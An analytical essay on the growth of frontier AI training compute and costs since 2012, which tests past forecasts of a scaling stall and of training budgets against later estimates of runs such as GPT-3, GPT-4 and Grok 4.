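|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2e25 FLOP | 1e25 | 3e25 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5e25 FLOP | 4e25 | 8e25 |

The match is close, but the test is not independent, because both models were in the data that produced the growth rates. Epoch AI also ran a fairer test using only models released before GPT-3, which gave growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier ones. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives between 8e24 and 7e25 FLOP for a run in March 2023. GPT-4 falls inside this range, which spans almost an order of magnitude. An analyst in June 2020 could have ruled out OpenAI's old trend, which would have produced a run of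 nearly 3e26 FLOP, and a slowdown to the pace of Moore's law, but could not have said much more.

Later estimates have stayed close to these. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that training compute for the ten largest models had grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. The result barely changed when it used the top five or top 15 models, or started the series in 2017 or 2019. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth for notable models at 4.4-fold a year since 2010. In November 2026, Epoch AI put growth for the largest language models at fivefold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Its summary page from mid-2026 gives the 90 per cent interval as four- to sixfold.

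| Estimate | Runs counted | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 prominent systems | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | the largest run | 2018 to 2020 | more than 24 months | less than 1.4-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 72 regular models | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 very large models | 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
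| Epoch AI, 2024 | top 10, without AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | top 10, with AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 7.0 months | 3.3-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | top 5 language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

### How the starting point changes the answer

Anyone can compute an average growth rate from two runs. Divide the later total by the earlier one and take the root that corresponds to the number of years between them:

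growth per year = (later run / earlier run)^(1 / years)

Frontier training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, took 3.1e23 FLOP. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, the largest it has published for any training run. That is about a 1,600-fold increase in 5.2 years. The growth rate is lower if measured from AlphaGo Zero, which came out in October 2017 and took 1.6e23 FLOP by OpenAI's count. From there to Grok 4, compute grew about 3,100-fold in 7.75 years, or 2.8-fold a year.

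| From | To | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 300,000-fold | 12-fold |
| AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3, May 2020 | 2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| GPT-3 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 1,600-fold | 4.2-fold |
| AlphaGo Zero | Grok 4 | 3,100-fold | 2.8-fold |
| AlexNet | Grok 4 | 1 billion-fold | 5-fold |

The growth rate in each row depends on the model it starts from. Starting from AlphaGo Zero could support the claim that scaling slowed drastically, while starting from AlexNet could support the claim that nothing changed. GPT-3 is the more informative baseline for judging the stall forecasts because both it and Grok 4 are language models from companies trying to build the most capable general system they could. AlphaGo Zero was a Go-playing system trained with an unusually large amount of compute.

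Over short periods, the growth estimate also depends on whether it tracks the largest run or the top five. Epoch AI's November figure corresponds to roughly 10,000-fold growth among the top five language models since 2020, six times the growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The main reason is probably that Epoch's series starts before GPT-3, when the largest language models were still well below the frontier, so it includes the last of their catch-up growth. That would also explain why the series shows fivefold growth a year, compared with 4.2-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

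At fivefold a year, the 10,000-fold increase would take 5.7 years. If the series begins in January 2020, the measured growth therefore ends around autumn 2025, more than a year before the date on the dashboard. Both growth figures are rounded, so this end date is approximate, but "fivefold a year since 2020" seems to rest mainly on models released by 2025.

### Estimating a run that nobody has described

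GPT-3's training compute total is reliable because OpenAI published the model's size and the amount of text it processed. For the many systems whose developers gave no total, Sevilla and colleagues followed OpenAI's 2018 post and either counted operations from the model's design or estimated the total from the hardware used. Where a paper contained enough detail for both methods, the two estimates usually agreed to within a factor of about two. They took that as the typical error and allowed for it by repeating their fits 1,000 times, with each estimate multiplied by a random number between a half and two.

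Errors of this size have little effect on the growth rate over a long period. If the true figure for Grok 4 were half or double the estimate, growth since GPT-3 would be 3.7-fold or 4.8-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold. An error that affected every model by the same factor would not change the growth rate. Errors that grew over time in one direction would bias it, which could happen as companies disclose less. A list of the largest runs also tends to include too many overestimates, because a model is more likely to make the list if analysts have overestimated its compute.

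When a company publishes neither the design nor the hardware, outsiders have to work backwards from whatever they can see. Vladimir Nesov, who posts such estimates on the forum LessWrong, did this for the Opus 4 series of Anthropic's Claude models. His starting point was the price of using the model and the profit margin that Anthropic probably earned, since together these limit how large the model can be. He arrived at about 650 billion active parameters, meaning those that take part in processing any one token, and assumed 120 tokens of training text for each. With six operations per parameter per token, the total is

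6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3e26 FLOP

In December 2026, after Anthropic had disclosed that most of its models took far less compute, Nesov revised the guess in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. He now thought the model might have about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens per parameter, which gives about 7e25 FLOP, a quarter of the original figure. The estimate rises with the square of the parameter count, because developers train larger models on more text. Overestimating the model's size by 44 per cent doubled the estimate, and assuming too many tokens per parameter doubled it again.

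Compute estimates also depend on the assumed numerical precision. Nesov's first figure assumed 8-bit arithmetic, but he now thinks Anthropic may have used 16-bit numbers. Two analysts who agree about the hardware can therefore still report totals that differ by a factor of two.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in his 4 December 2026 article on pacing the frontier that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, had taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and many had taken considerably less. Public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same on X and added that the totals include post-training, which is largely reinforcement learning. This answers the most obvious objection, that Anthropic had moved most of its compute into a stage it wasn't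 counting.

McCandlish's reason for publishing figures that companies normally keep secret was that rules which apply only above 1e26 FLOP could miss highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 1e25 since June. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data. If so, outsiders may have overestimated the compute of Anthropic's runs by more than that of other companies' runs, and it would be wrong to scale down every estimate for a recent model by the same factor.

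The disclosure does not change the trend up to 2024, which is based on other companies' models. It affects later years only if Epoch AI's fit includes Claude models at estimates above 1e26 FLOP, in which case some of the points are too high and so is the slope. Otherwise the slope stays the same, because a 2026 model trained with less than 1e26 FLOP would probably not rank among the five largest. Epoch AI last updated its dashboard a month before the disclosure, so its fivefold figure does not account for it.

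The bigger change is that in 2026, at least at one leading company, the largest training runs no longer reliably produced the leading models. They had tended to do so for most of the period since 2012. If the largest run had grown 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3, it would have passed 1e26 FLOP in about June 2024, but some of the most capable models of 2026 needed less compute than that.

Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier with no single run above 1e26 FLOP, even if it set no limit on the speed of its own research. Lohn and Musser predicted a shift towards algorithms, but they expected it to happen because compute would become unaffordable. Anthropic is still buying compute, and Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute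 and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and much of it goes into experiments and synthetic data, which OpenAI's 2018 definition of training compute leaves out.

### Has any run passed Grok 4?

In mid-2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI's summary page still listed it as the largest known training run. This is limited evidence that no larger run had taken place, because the page is not fully up to date. For example, it names a data centre with the equivalent of 700,000 H100 chips as the largest in the world, while the November dashboard lists one with 1.5 million. A company could also have done a larger run without outsiders being able to estimate its compute.

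If Grok 4 was still the largest training run in December 2026, frontier compute had not grown for 17 months, and average growth since GPT-3 would fall from 4.2-fold to about 3.1-fold a year. Continued 4.2-fold annual growth would have required a run of nearly 4e27 FLOP by then, about eight times the size of Grok 4. Growth of fivefold a year from Grok 4 would have required almost 5e27.

Anthropic's disclosure does not rule out a run of that size. Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026, and it does not cover other companies. Nesov guesses that Fable 5, one of Anthropic's largest models, took about 3e26 FLOP, which is less than Grok 4 used. He expects its successor to need about 1.5e27 FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, so pretraining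 is unlikely to begin before January 2027.

A gap of 17 months is not unusual enough to establish a stall. By OpenAI's count, the compute used by the largest training run doubled only once in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. It then grew about 65-fold in less than three years. The earlier gap followed an outlier, since AlphaGo Zero had used far more compute than other projects of its time. Grok 4 lies almost exactly on the line through GPT-3, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so a long pause after it would be harder to dismiss.

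## How accurate were the cost forecasts?

The analysts who expected OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend to end were right, but cost did not end it. The trend was over by about the time OpenAI published it, and GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, cost only a few million dollars, far less than the $20 billion Carey had assumed a company could pay for one run. The largest runs then went back to growing about fourfold a year, but the best available estimates still put every known run under $2 billion.

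The table scores each forecast against the three meanings of a stall.

| Forecast | Growth slower than the 3.4-month trend | Growth at the pace of Moore's law | No growth in the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Correct | Untested: he expected it once spending hit a limit | Not forecast |
| *On AI and Compute*, 2019 | Correct | Not forecast | Not forecast |
| Pesenti, 2019 | Correct | Wrong: his cost ceiling implied it | Not forecast |
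| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Correct | No rate given | Rejected, correctly so far |
| Lohn, 2023 | Correct | No rate given | Not forecast |

Carey's dates were upper bounds, so the trend's early end does not contradict them. He expected training runs to grow at the pace of Moore's law after that, but this is untested because no developer has reached the economic barrier that he thought would slow growth. Read as a general forecast of growth after the trend ended, his expectation was far too low, since the largest run grew 1,600-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

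The 2019 essay *On AI and Compute* contained the most useful forecast of the group, that a run of 1e25 FLOP would happen by March 2024 even if growth slowed. GPT-4, at an estimated 2e25 FLOP, arrived a year earlier. The essay's cost estimate of $700 million was much too high, partly because it assumed the run would happen within a year, on 2019 hardware.

Pesenti made the only forecast that events have plainly contradicted. He was right that costs could not keep rising tenfold a year, but he also said the cost of a top experiment would not reach nine figures. OpenAI said it spent $100 million on GPT-4, as Lohn notes, and Pesenti's employer, since renamed Meta, later trained Llama 3.1 405B with about twice GPT-4's compute. His forecast also fails if a stall means slowing to the pace of Moore's law, because with spending held below $100 million, runs could have grown only as fast as chips became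 cheaper.

Lohn and Musser predicted that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not broken already, and it already had. They correctly expected growth to "slow rather than end abruptly", but any growth slower than the trend's 11.5-fold a year would have fit that prediction. They also doubted that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as was spent on the search for the Higgs boson, and so far no one has.

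### How large the runs would have been

The forecasters were pricing training runs far larger than any that developers were building. Carey calculated that the trend would reach 1.3e7 petaFLOPS-days, or about 1.1e27 FLOP, when it hit his cap for companies in spring 2022. That is twice the compute of Grok 4, which was still the largest publicly known run in mid-2026. With the error in his footnotes corrected, the trend would hit the cap in January 2022 at about 6e26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4 used three and a half years later.

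Lohn and Musser's trend line implied that the largest training run at the end of 2021 would take about 9e25 FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest run then known. At the average growth rate between GPT-3 and Grok 4, developers would have reached 9e25 FLOP around mid-2024, about two and a half years later than the line implied.

The two projections differ about sevenfold for nearly the same date, mainly because Carey started from an outlier. He used AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaFLOPS-days as the size of the largest run in July 2018, when the trend line that Lohn and Musser later used was at about 200. Starting from the trend line would have given his companies roughly another year.

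Lohn and Musser's forecast had a different problem, because the trend line they used already no longer matched the data. Their introduction describes the 3.4-month doubling as continuing "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3, although they also calculate that GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the line predicted. That gap is hard to see on a chart that covers a 600,000-fold increase. By the end of 2021 the gap had grown to about a hundredfold, but they still used the line's value as the starting point for the dates in their cost forecast.

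Starting from the largest real run would have delayed every date by 6.6 doublings, or about 23 months. A run on the trend would then have cost more than US GDP in about May 2028 instead of June 2026. The hundredfold error in the starting point therefore made the date for each benchmark wrong, but it did not change the conclusion that the trend could not last. A reader in 2022 could easily have taken the original dates to mean that developers were months away from multibillion-dollar runs.

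### What one run costs

Developers rarely publish what they spend, and estimates for the same model can differ twentyfold depending on which costs they include. The Epoch AI and Stanford University study *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculated costs in several ways.

Their preferred method charges a run only for the value that its hardware loses during training, plus electricity. It starts from the price of the chips, the servers around them and the network that connects them. It then assumes that this value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which the price-performance of machine-learning GPUs had improved, so hardware is worth about 72 per cent of its price after a year. The hardware cost of a run is

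amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

The last two factors multiply to 0.32 a year, so a run that occupies its chips for three months uses up about 8 per cent of their starting value. Electricity adds about a tenth to the hardware cost on average.

The simpler cloud-rental method multiplies the chip-hours by the hourly price that a cloud provider charged for the same kind of chip. Lohn and Musser used it to price the trend. Cottier and colleagues found that it gives costs about twice as high, on average, as the other method. They expect it to overstate the cost of frontier models, because the developers usually own their chips or have private rental deals.

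A third estimate covers the whole cost of developing a model, including experiments, failed runs and staff. For this, Cottier and colleagues assumed that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost for the four models they studied.

| What the figure covers | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final run: loss of hardware value and electricity | $40 million |
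| Final run: cloud rental, at the average ratio of two | about $80 million |
| Whole development: loss of hardware value only | $90 million |
| Whole development: hardware, electricity and staff | roughly $140 million to $190 million |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million |

The fourth row is calculated from the $90 million above it and hardware's 47 to 64 per cent share of total development cost. Gemini Ultra's final training run cost only an estimated $30 million, although it used more compute than GPT-4. That estimate is less certain than the one for GPT-4 because Google makes its own TPUs and does not sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what the chips cost to produce.

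Across 41 models that were among the ten largest at release, the cost of the final training run rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices gave 2.5-fold. Cottier and colleagues extended the trend from GPT-4 and predicted a run costing $1 billion by the start of 2027. They noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected a single run to cost close to that in 2024. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the growth in training costs higher, at 3.5-fold a year. This is consistent with its other figures, because if compute grows fivefold a year and price-performance improves by 49 per cent, costs rise about 3.4-fold.

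If training costs grew at these rates, 2.4 or 3.5 times a year, from GPT-4's $40 million, Grok 4 cost roughly $300 million or $740 million in July 2025. Grok 4 took 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, so if price-performance had improved 2.5-fold by then, the run cost about ten times as much, or $400 million. All three figures are extrapolations from the one estimate for GPT-4, and using cloud prices would roughly double them.

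On the same assumptions, a final training run would reach Carey's company cap of $20 billion between 2028 and 2030, six to eight years later than he calculated. If the cap has to cover buying the hardware, a developer would reach it in about September 2026. That date assumes that the $800 million cost of buying GPT-4's hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for purchase costs. Carey counted only part of the hardware's cost for AlphaGo Zero, so the cost of the run itself is the fairer comparison. But a developer that doesn't rent its hardware still has to raise the purchase price before training starts.

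### The GPT-4 that CSET imagined

Lohn and Musser estimated the cost of training a hypothetical GPT-4 fourteen months before OpenAI released the real one. Their imagined model had 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3. They estimated that training it would take at least 3.9e25 FLOP, which would occupy 7,600 GPUs for a year and cost about $200 million.

Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2e25 FLOP, or about 230,000 petaFLOPS-days, which is about half the forecast amount. At the forecast's price of $450 per petaFLOPS-day, that would have cost $104 million, close to the $100 million that OpenAI gave.

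In 2023, Lohn asked instead how much compute $100 million would buy. Eight A100 GPUs cost $32.77 an hour at Amazon's full price and $11.57 on a three-year contract, so the money would pay for between 24 million and 69 million GPU-hours. At 163 trillion operations per second per GPU, that is 1.4e25 to 4.1e25 FLOP. Both the 2022 figure and the later estimate for GPT-4 fall inside this range.

The agreement was partly luck, because the imagined model was very different from the real one. Lohn and Musser had used an equation OpenAI published in 2020 for the least compute that would effectively train a model of a given size. At six operations per parameter per token, 3.9e25 FLOP would train a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 on about 370 billion tokens, only slightly more text than GPT-3 had processed. Google researchers then showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers get better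 results by training smaller models on much more text.

Under the Chinchilla rule as Lohn applies it, training a model with a trillion parameters takes 1.27e26 FLOP. Compute rises with the square of the parameter count, so a 17.5-trillion-parameter model would need about 4e28 FLOP, a thousand times the 2022 estimate. Lohn calculated that the real GPT-4, if it was a single model, had only a few hundred billion parameters. The 2022 estimate came close because OpenAI's budget happened to be about what Lohn and Musser had imagined, though OpenAI spent it on a different kind of model.

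Their 100-trillion-parameter example matched a later training run even more closely. They allotted it 83,000 GPUs for a year, which would deliver about 4.3e26 FLOP at the speed they assumed. In 2025 xAI, a private company, trained Grok 4 with slightly more compute, probably for less than half of the $2 billion they had thought a state could afford.

### Would progress depend on algorithms?

Lohn and Musser also forecast that progress would "rest far more on a shift towards efficiency in both algorithms and hardware" than on large increases in compute. But developers kept increasing compute, and the largest known training run grew several hundredfold between the end of 2021 and July 2025.

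The forecast required a reversal of past experience, in which growth in compute had contributed more than better algorithms. Lohn and Musser reported that by 2018 researchers could match AlexNet with a twenty-fifth of the computation it had needed in 2012, while the compute used in the largest runs had risen 300,000-fold. Algorithms had therefore supplied about a fifth of the combined gain, or 1.4 of 6.9 orders of magnitude. Lohn and Musser warned that algorithms would have to improve much faster to make up for a slowdown in compute.

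Kaplan now describes such a reversal, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do. Some of his evidence concerns models that improved without better pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149.

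These comparisons show that reinforcement learning can do what larger pretraining runs used to do. They are weaker evidence that algorithms have replaced compute, because reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute. The companies measure loss on different data sets, and Anthropic ran its capability tests under varying settings.

Better algorithms also depend on compute in two other ways. Researchers find them by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

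(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, ten times as much labour speeds up progress 3.5-fold, and ten times as much research compute speeds it up 2.8-fold. The exponents are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, the advice to favour talent over computing power amounts to a slight preference at most.

Some algorithms also bring large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token, might save 10 per cent of the compute in a run of 1e20 FLOP but make a run of 1e25 FLOP four times as efficient. Attributing the whole fourfold gain to algorithms would ignore the growth in compute that made it possible.

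In his reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that improvements in pretraining methods during 2026 helped about as much as tripling compute would. If so, a developer could now match Fable 5, which he estimates used 3e26 FLOP, with about 1e26. That threefold gain is smaller than the fivefold annual growth in compute that Epoch AI reports since 2020.

The second forecast was wrong for the years just after Lohn and Musser published it. It looks partly right in 2026, at least for Anthropic, though not because larger training runs became unaffordable.

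### Lohn's second look

Lohn returned to the subject in December 2023 and found that growth in the compute of the largest models "appears to be slowing". He kept only models that had used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder, and compared how well a straight line and a bending line fit them. By one statistical test, the chance that the straight line was the better description was one in fifty million.

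Compute growth did slow, as Epoch AI's 2024 analysis also found, but it was still about fourfold a year afterward. Lohn suggested that the likely cause was diminishing returns, which had made companies reluctant to spend more. That explanation fits the timing poorly, because growth slowed when the largest training runs cost a few million dollars and picked up again as they became more expensive.

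His main evidence for diminishing returns came from OpenAI's tests of models of different sizes on 23 programming problems. Converting the sizes to dollars, he calculated that a $10 million model would solve a problem about 64 per cent of the time, a $100 million model about 74 per cent, a $1 billion model about 80 per cent, and a $1 trillion model just over 91 per cent. A system built on GPT-4 had already scored 94.4 per cent by using the existing model more cleverly.

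The calculation supports Lohn's view that ingenuity can beat scale on a particular test. But it is a poor guide to what companies will pay, because a pass rate has to flatten as it nears 100 per cent, no matter how valuable the model becomes on harder work. Lohn himself wrote that small improvements might "unlock" valuable abilities and justify the cost.

Lohn also pointed to the widening intervals between OpenAI's models, about 250 days from GPT-1 to GPT-2, then 500, then 1,000. He found it believable that OpenAI was not training a GPT-5. Another doubling of the interval would have put GPT-5 in September 2028, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. Release dates are also a weak measure of training compute. Google announced Gemini Ultra, with an estimated 2.5 times the training compute of GPT-4, in the same month that Lohn's paper came out.

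CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, a one-page version of the paper, describes demand for the largest models as slowing. Part of the evidence was that users of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, downloaded the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA 25 times as often as the largest. But as Lohn acknowledged, the most capable models were proprietary and not on the site. The download counts therefore left out the customers most likely to want the largest models.

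### Right about the trend, wrong about the limit

The forecasters were right about the specific claim they were answering. OpenAI had suggested that its trend might last several more years. Carey showed that this would soon require impossible sums, as did Lohn and Musser, and the conclusion holds even with generous budgets, cheaper chips and a much lower starting point. They also expected training runs to keep growing, though Lohn and Musser's cost estimates for runs the size of GPT-4 and Grok 4 were too high by a factor of two to seven. Their general worry about money remains reasonable. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary of the 2024 cost study, still lists investment as a key potential bottleneck, because developers will struggle to raise capital unless investors expect a return.

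The most serious criticism of the forecasts is that they gave readers the wrong idea of what would happen next. Each began with a budget and worked out when the trend would exhaust it, but the trend had stopped while spending was still far below that limit. The limit therefore could not explain the slowdown or predict how long it would last. The slowdown lasted until about 2021. Lohn and Musser warned of an "impending slowdown" in January 2022, just as the largest runs were beginning several years of faster growth.

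This criticism applies more to Lohn and Musser than to Carey, who wrote before anyone had data on what came after AlphaGo Zero. Lohn and Musser had four more years of data and noticed that the largest training runs had fallen below the trend line, but they still advised governments about computing power without estimating how fast the runs were growing.

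## Why did investment after ChatGPT exceed expectations?

Investment in AI computing exceeded expectations mainly because companies could now sell computing as a product. Before 2022, analysts treated training runs as research expenses and asked how much a company or government would spend on research. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, hundreds of millions of people started using language models, and many of them paid. Technology companies then bought more chips than any research budget would have justified, and they could train new models on the same chips.

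Three amounts are easy to confuse here:

- The cost of a final run covers the chip time that goes into one finished model. For Grok 4 it was probably between $300 million and $740 million.
- A lab's compute bill covers everything it rents in a year, including experiments and the chips that answer users' requests. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it will spend $50 billion in 2026.
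- Industry capital spending covers the data centres and chips that companies buy and keep for years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026).

The four companies have since raised their spending plans for 2026. In *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026), Fortune put the plans at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total of about $740 billion includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

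Capital spending, compute bills and the cost of final training runs overlap, so adding them would count the same chips more than once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. If Microsoft buys a chip and later rents it to OpenAI, the purchase counts as capital spending and the rent is part of OpenAI's compute bill. Some of that rent may also be part of the cost of a final training run.

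Some forecasters came close on the cost of a final training run, but others greatly underestimated it. None of the forecasters who predicted a stall tried to forecast industry capital spending, and anyone who used their budget caps to estimate it would have expected far too little.

### The spending path in Cotra's report

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed spending forecast of the period. Her 2020 report, known as the "biological anchors" report, estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the compute such a system would need from biological quantities, such as the amount of computation in a human brain. She also needed to forecast what the largest training run would cost each year. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced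 the report, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, 2023) describes Cotra's spending assumptions. Cotra thought that the most expensive unpublished training run had probably cost between $2 million and $8 million by the time she wrote. She expected the cost to double every six months until it reached $1 billion in 2025, and then to double about every two years, reaching $100 billion by 2040.

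Cotra based the second stage on how much money companies could raise. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and she thought a large technology company might borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion for a project that promised a transformative model. From this she estimated that a project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040. She expected the whole project to cost two to ten times as much as its final training run, so she allowed $100 billion for the run.

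Cotra priced compute at rental rates, so estimates based on cloud prices are the fairest comparison.

| Date | Cotra's largest run | Largest known run, at cloud prices |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | at least $20 million | GPT-3, about $4.6 million |
| End of 2021 | at least $80 million | no known run at this cost until GPT-4, about $80 million, announced in March 2023 |
| 2025 | $1 billion | Grok 4, about $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion |
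| 2040 | $100 billion | not yet known |

Cotra set her early milestones too soon, even though she had allowed for a delay between training a model and publishing it. Her figure for 2025, $1 billion, falls within the range for Grok 4, but many readers thought it too high at the time. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, said the number was starting to sound "kind of absurd", because OpenAI's founders had started the company with $1 billion. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called it too high. Cotra herself became less confident in August 2022, after technology shares had fallen sharply and three months before ChatGPT came out.

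Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* reached a similar figure by extending past costs. Its central estimate for 2025 was $380 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion. The cost of the largest run was therefore reasonably predictable, both from past trends and from what companies could afford.

### Forecasters who started from current costs

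Skilled forecasters using a different method did much worse. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It asked how much anyone would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median answer for 2024 was $35 million. By July 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar had judged that forecast too low.

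The superforecasters' longer-term answers were further off. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the largest experiment would double only every 8.4 years, reaching roughly $300 million in 2050. Even the lowest estimate of Grok 4's training cost is about that much, so Grok 4 reached the level they forecast for 2050 some 25 years early.

Many forecasters had estimated current costs and added a modest multiplier. One team argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, and another pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. A third cited an AI Impacts note saying that the trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024 and could not last. Those figures are Carey's, so at least one team used a stall forecast as a reason to expect low spending. Carey had shown that the 3.4-month doubling trend would become unaffordable, but this did not imply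 that spending would stay near $10 million.

Some teams also correctly argued that wealthy companies would compete strongly and that spending would rise as AI created more value, but these arguments did not change the median forecast much.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, concluded that Cotra had been "pretty close" on willingness to spend. Her large error was in algorithmic progress. She had assumed that training would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but it became about three times as efficient. The retrospective also credits her with more or less predicting the building of giant data centres. That goes too far, because she forecast the price of one training run, and a $1 billion run would have been less than 0.25 per cent of the four companies' capital spending in 2025.

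### Caps taken from research budgets and megaprojects

Every forecaster who set a cap on training-run spending based it on a comparison with other large expenditures. Carey used company research budgets and government megaprojects, and Lohn and Musser later used similar government projects. Cotra based her long-run ceiling, 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest national economy, on the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

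By Cotra's figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7 per cent of one year's GDP over five years, or 0.34 per cent a year, and Apollo cost 3.6 per cent over its four peak years, or 0.9 per cent a year. She thought a transformative AI project might be worth slightly more, at 1 per cent a year for five years. If the final training run took a fifth of that, it would cost 1 per cent of one year's GDP. If spending on a run doubled every two years from $1 billion in 2025, it would reach this ceiling in the early 2040s.

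Her Apollo figure, like Lohn and Musser's, looks too high because it exceeds NASA's entire peak budget. Estimates of the Manhattan Project's peak spending also vary, from 0.5 per cent in Astral Codex Ten's review to Carey's 1 per cent. These differences are too small to matter compared with the spending that followed.

Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) puts 1 per cent of US GDP at a little over $310 billion. The shares for 2025 and 2026 in the table use that figure.

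| Spending in one year | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's final run, 2025 | $0.3 billion to $0.74 billion | 0.001 to 0.002 per cent |
| OpenAI's compute bill, 2025 | $16 billion | 0.05 per cent |
| OpenAI's compute bill, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.16 per cent |
| Manhattan Project, average over five years | | 0.34 per cent |
| NASA's budget at its 1966 peak | $4.5 billion | 0.55 per cent |
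| Carey's cap for a government, and Cotra's ceiling | | 1 per cent |
| Capital spending by the four companies, 2025 | $410 billion | 1.3 per cent |
| Capital spending planned by the four companies, 2026 | $740 billion | 2.4 per cent |

Epoch AI's estimate for all AI capital spending in 2026 is higher still, at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3 per cent of US GDP. About every 12 days in 2025, the four companies spent as much as the search for the Higgs boson had cost.

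No training run has come near the spending caps based on the Manhattan Project and Apollo, so the caps have not failed as limits on a single run. But they were a poor guide to total investment in AI computing, because they were based on government projects whose output was never sold. Each project had one customer, and its budget depended on what Congress would approve for a single goal. A company that expects to earn money from its chips can keep buying them as long as it expects the revenue to cover the cost, and investors will lend it more than it could set aside for research.

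Research budgets were a poor guide to investment because most of the chips that Amazon buys are for its customers, who pay to use them. Amazon's whole research and development budget in 2017 was $22.6 billion, and it now plans to spend nearly ten times as much on capital projects in one year. Carey was asking how much Amazon would spend on one experiment, and his cap was generous for that.

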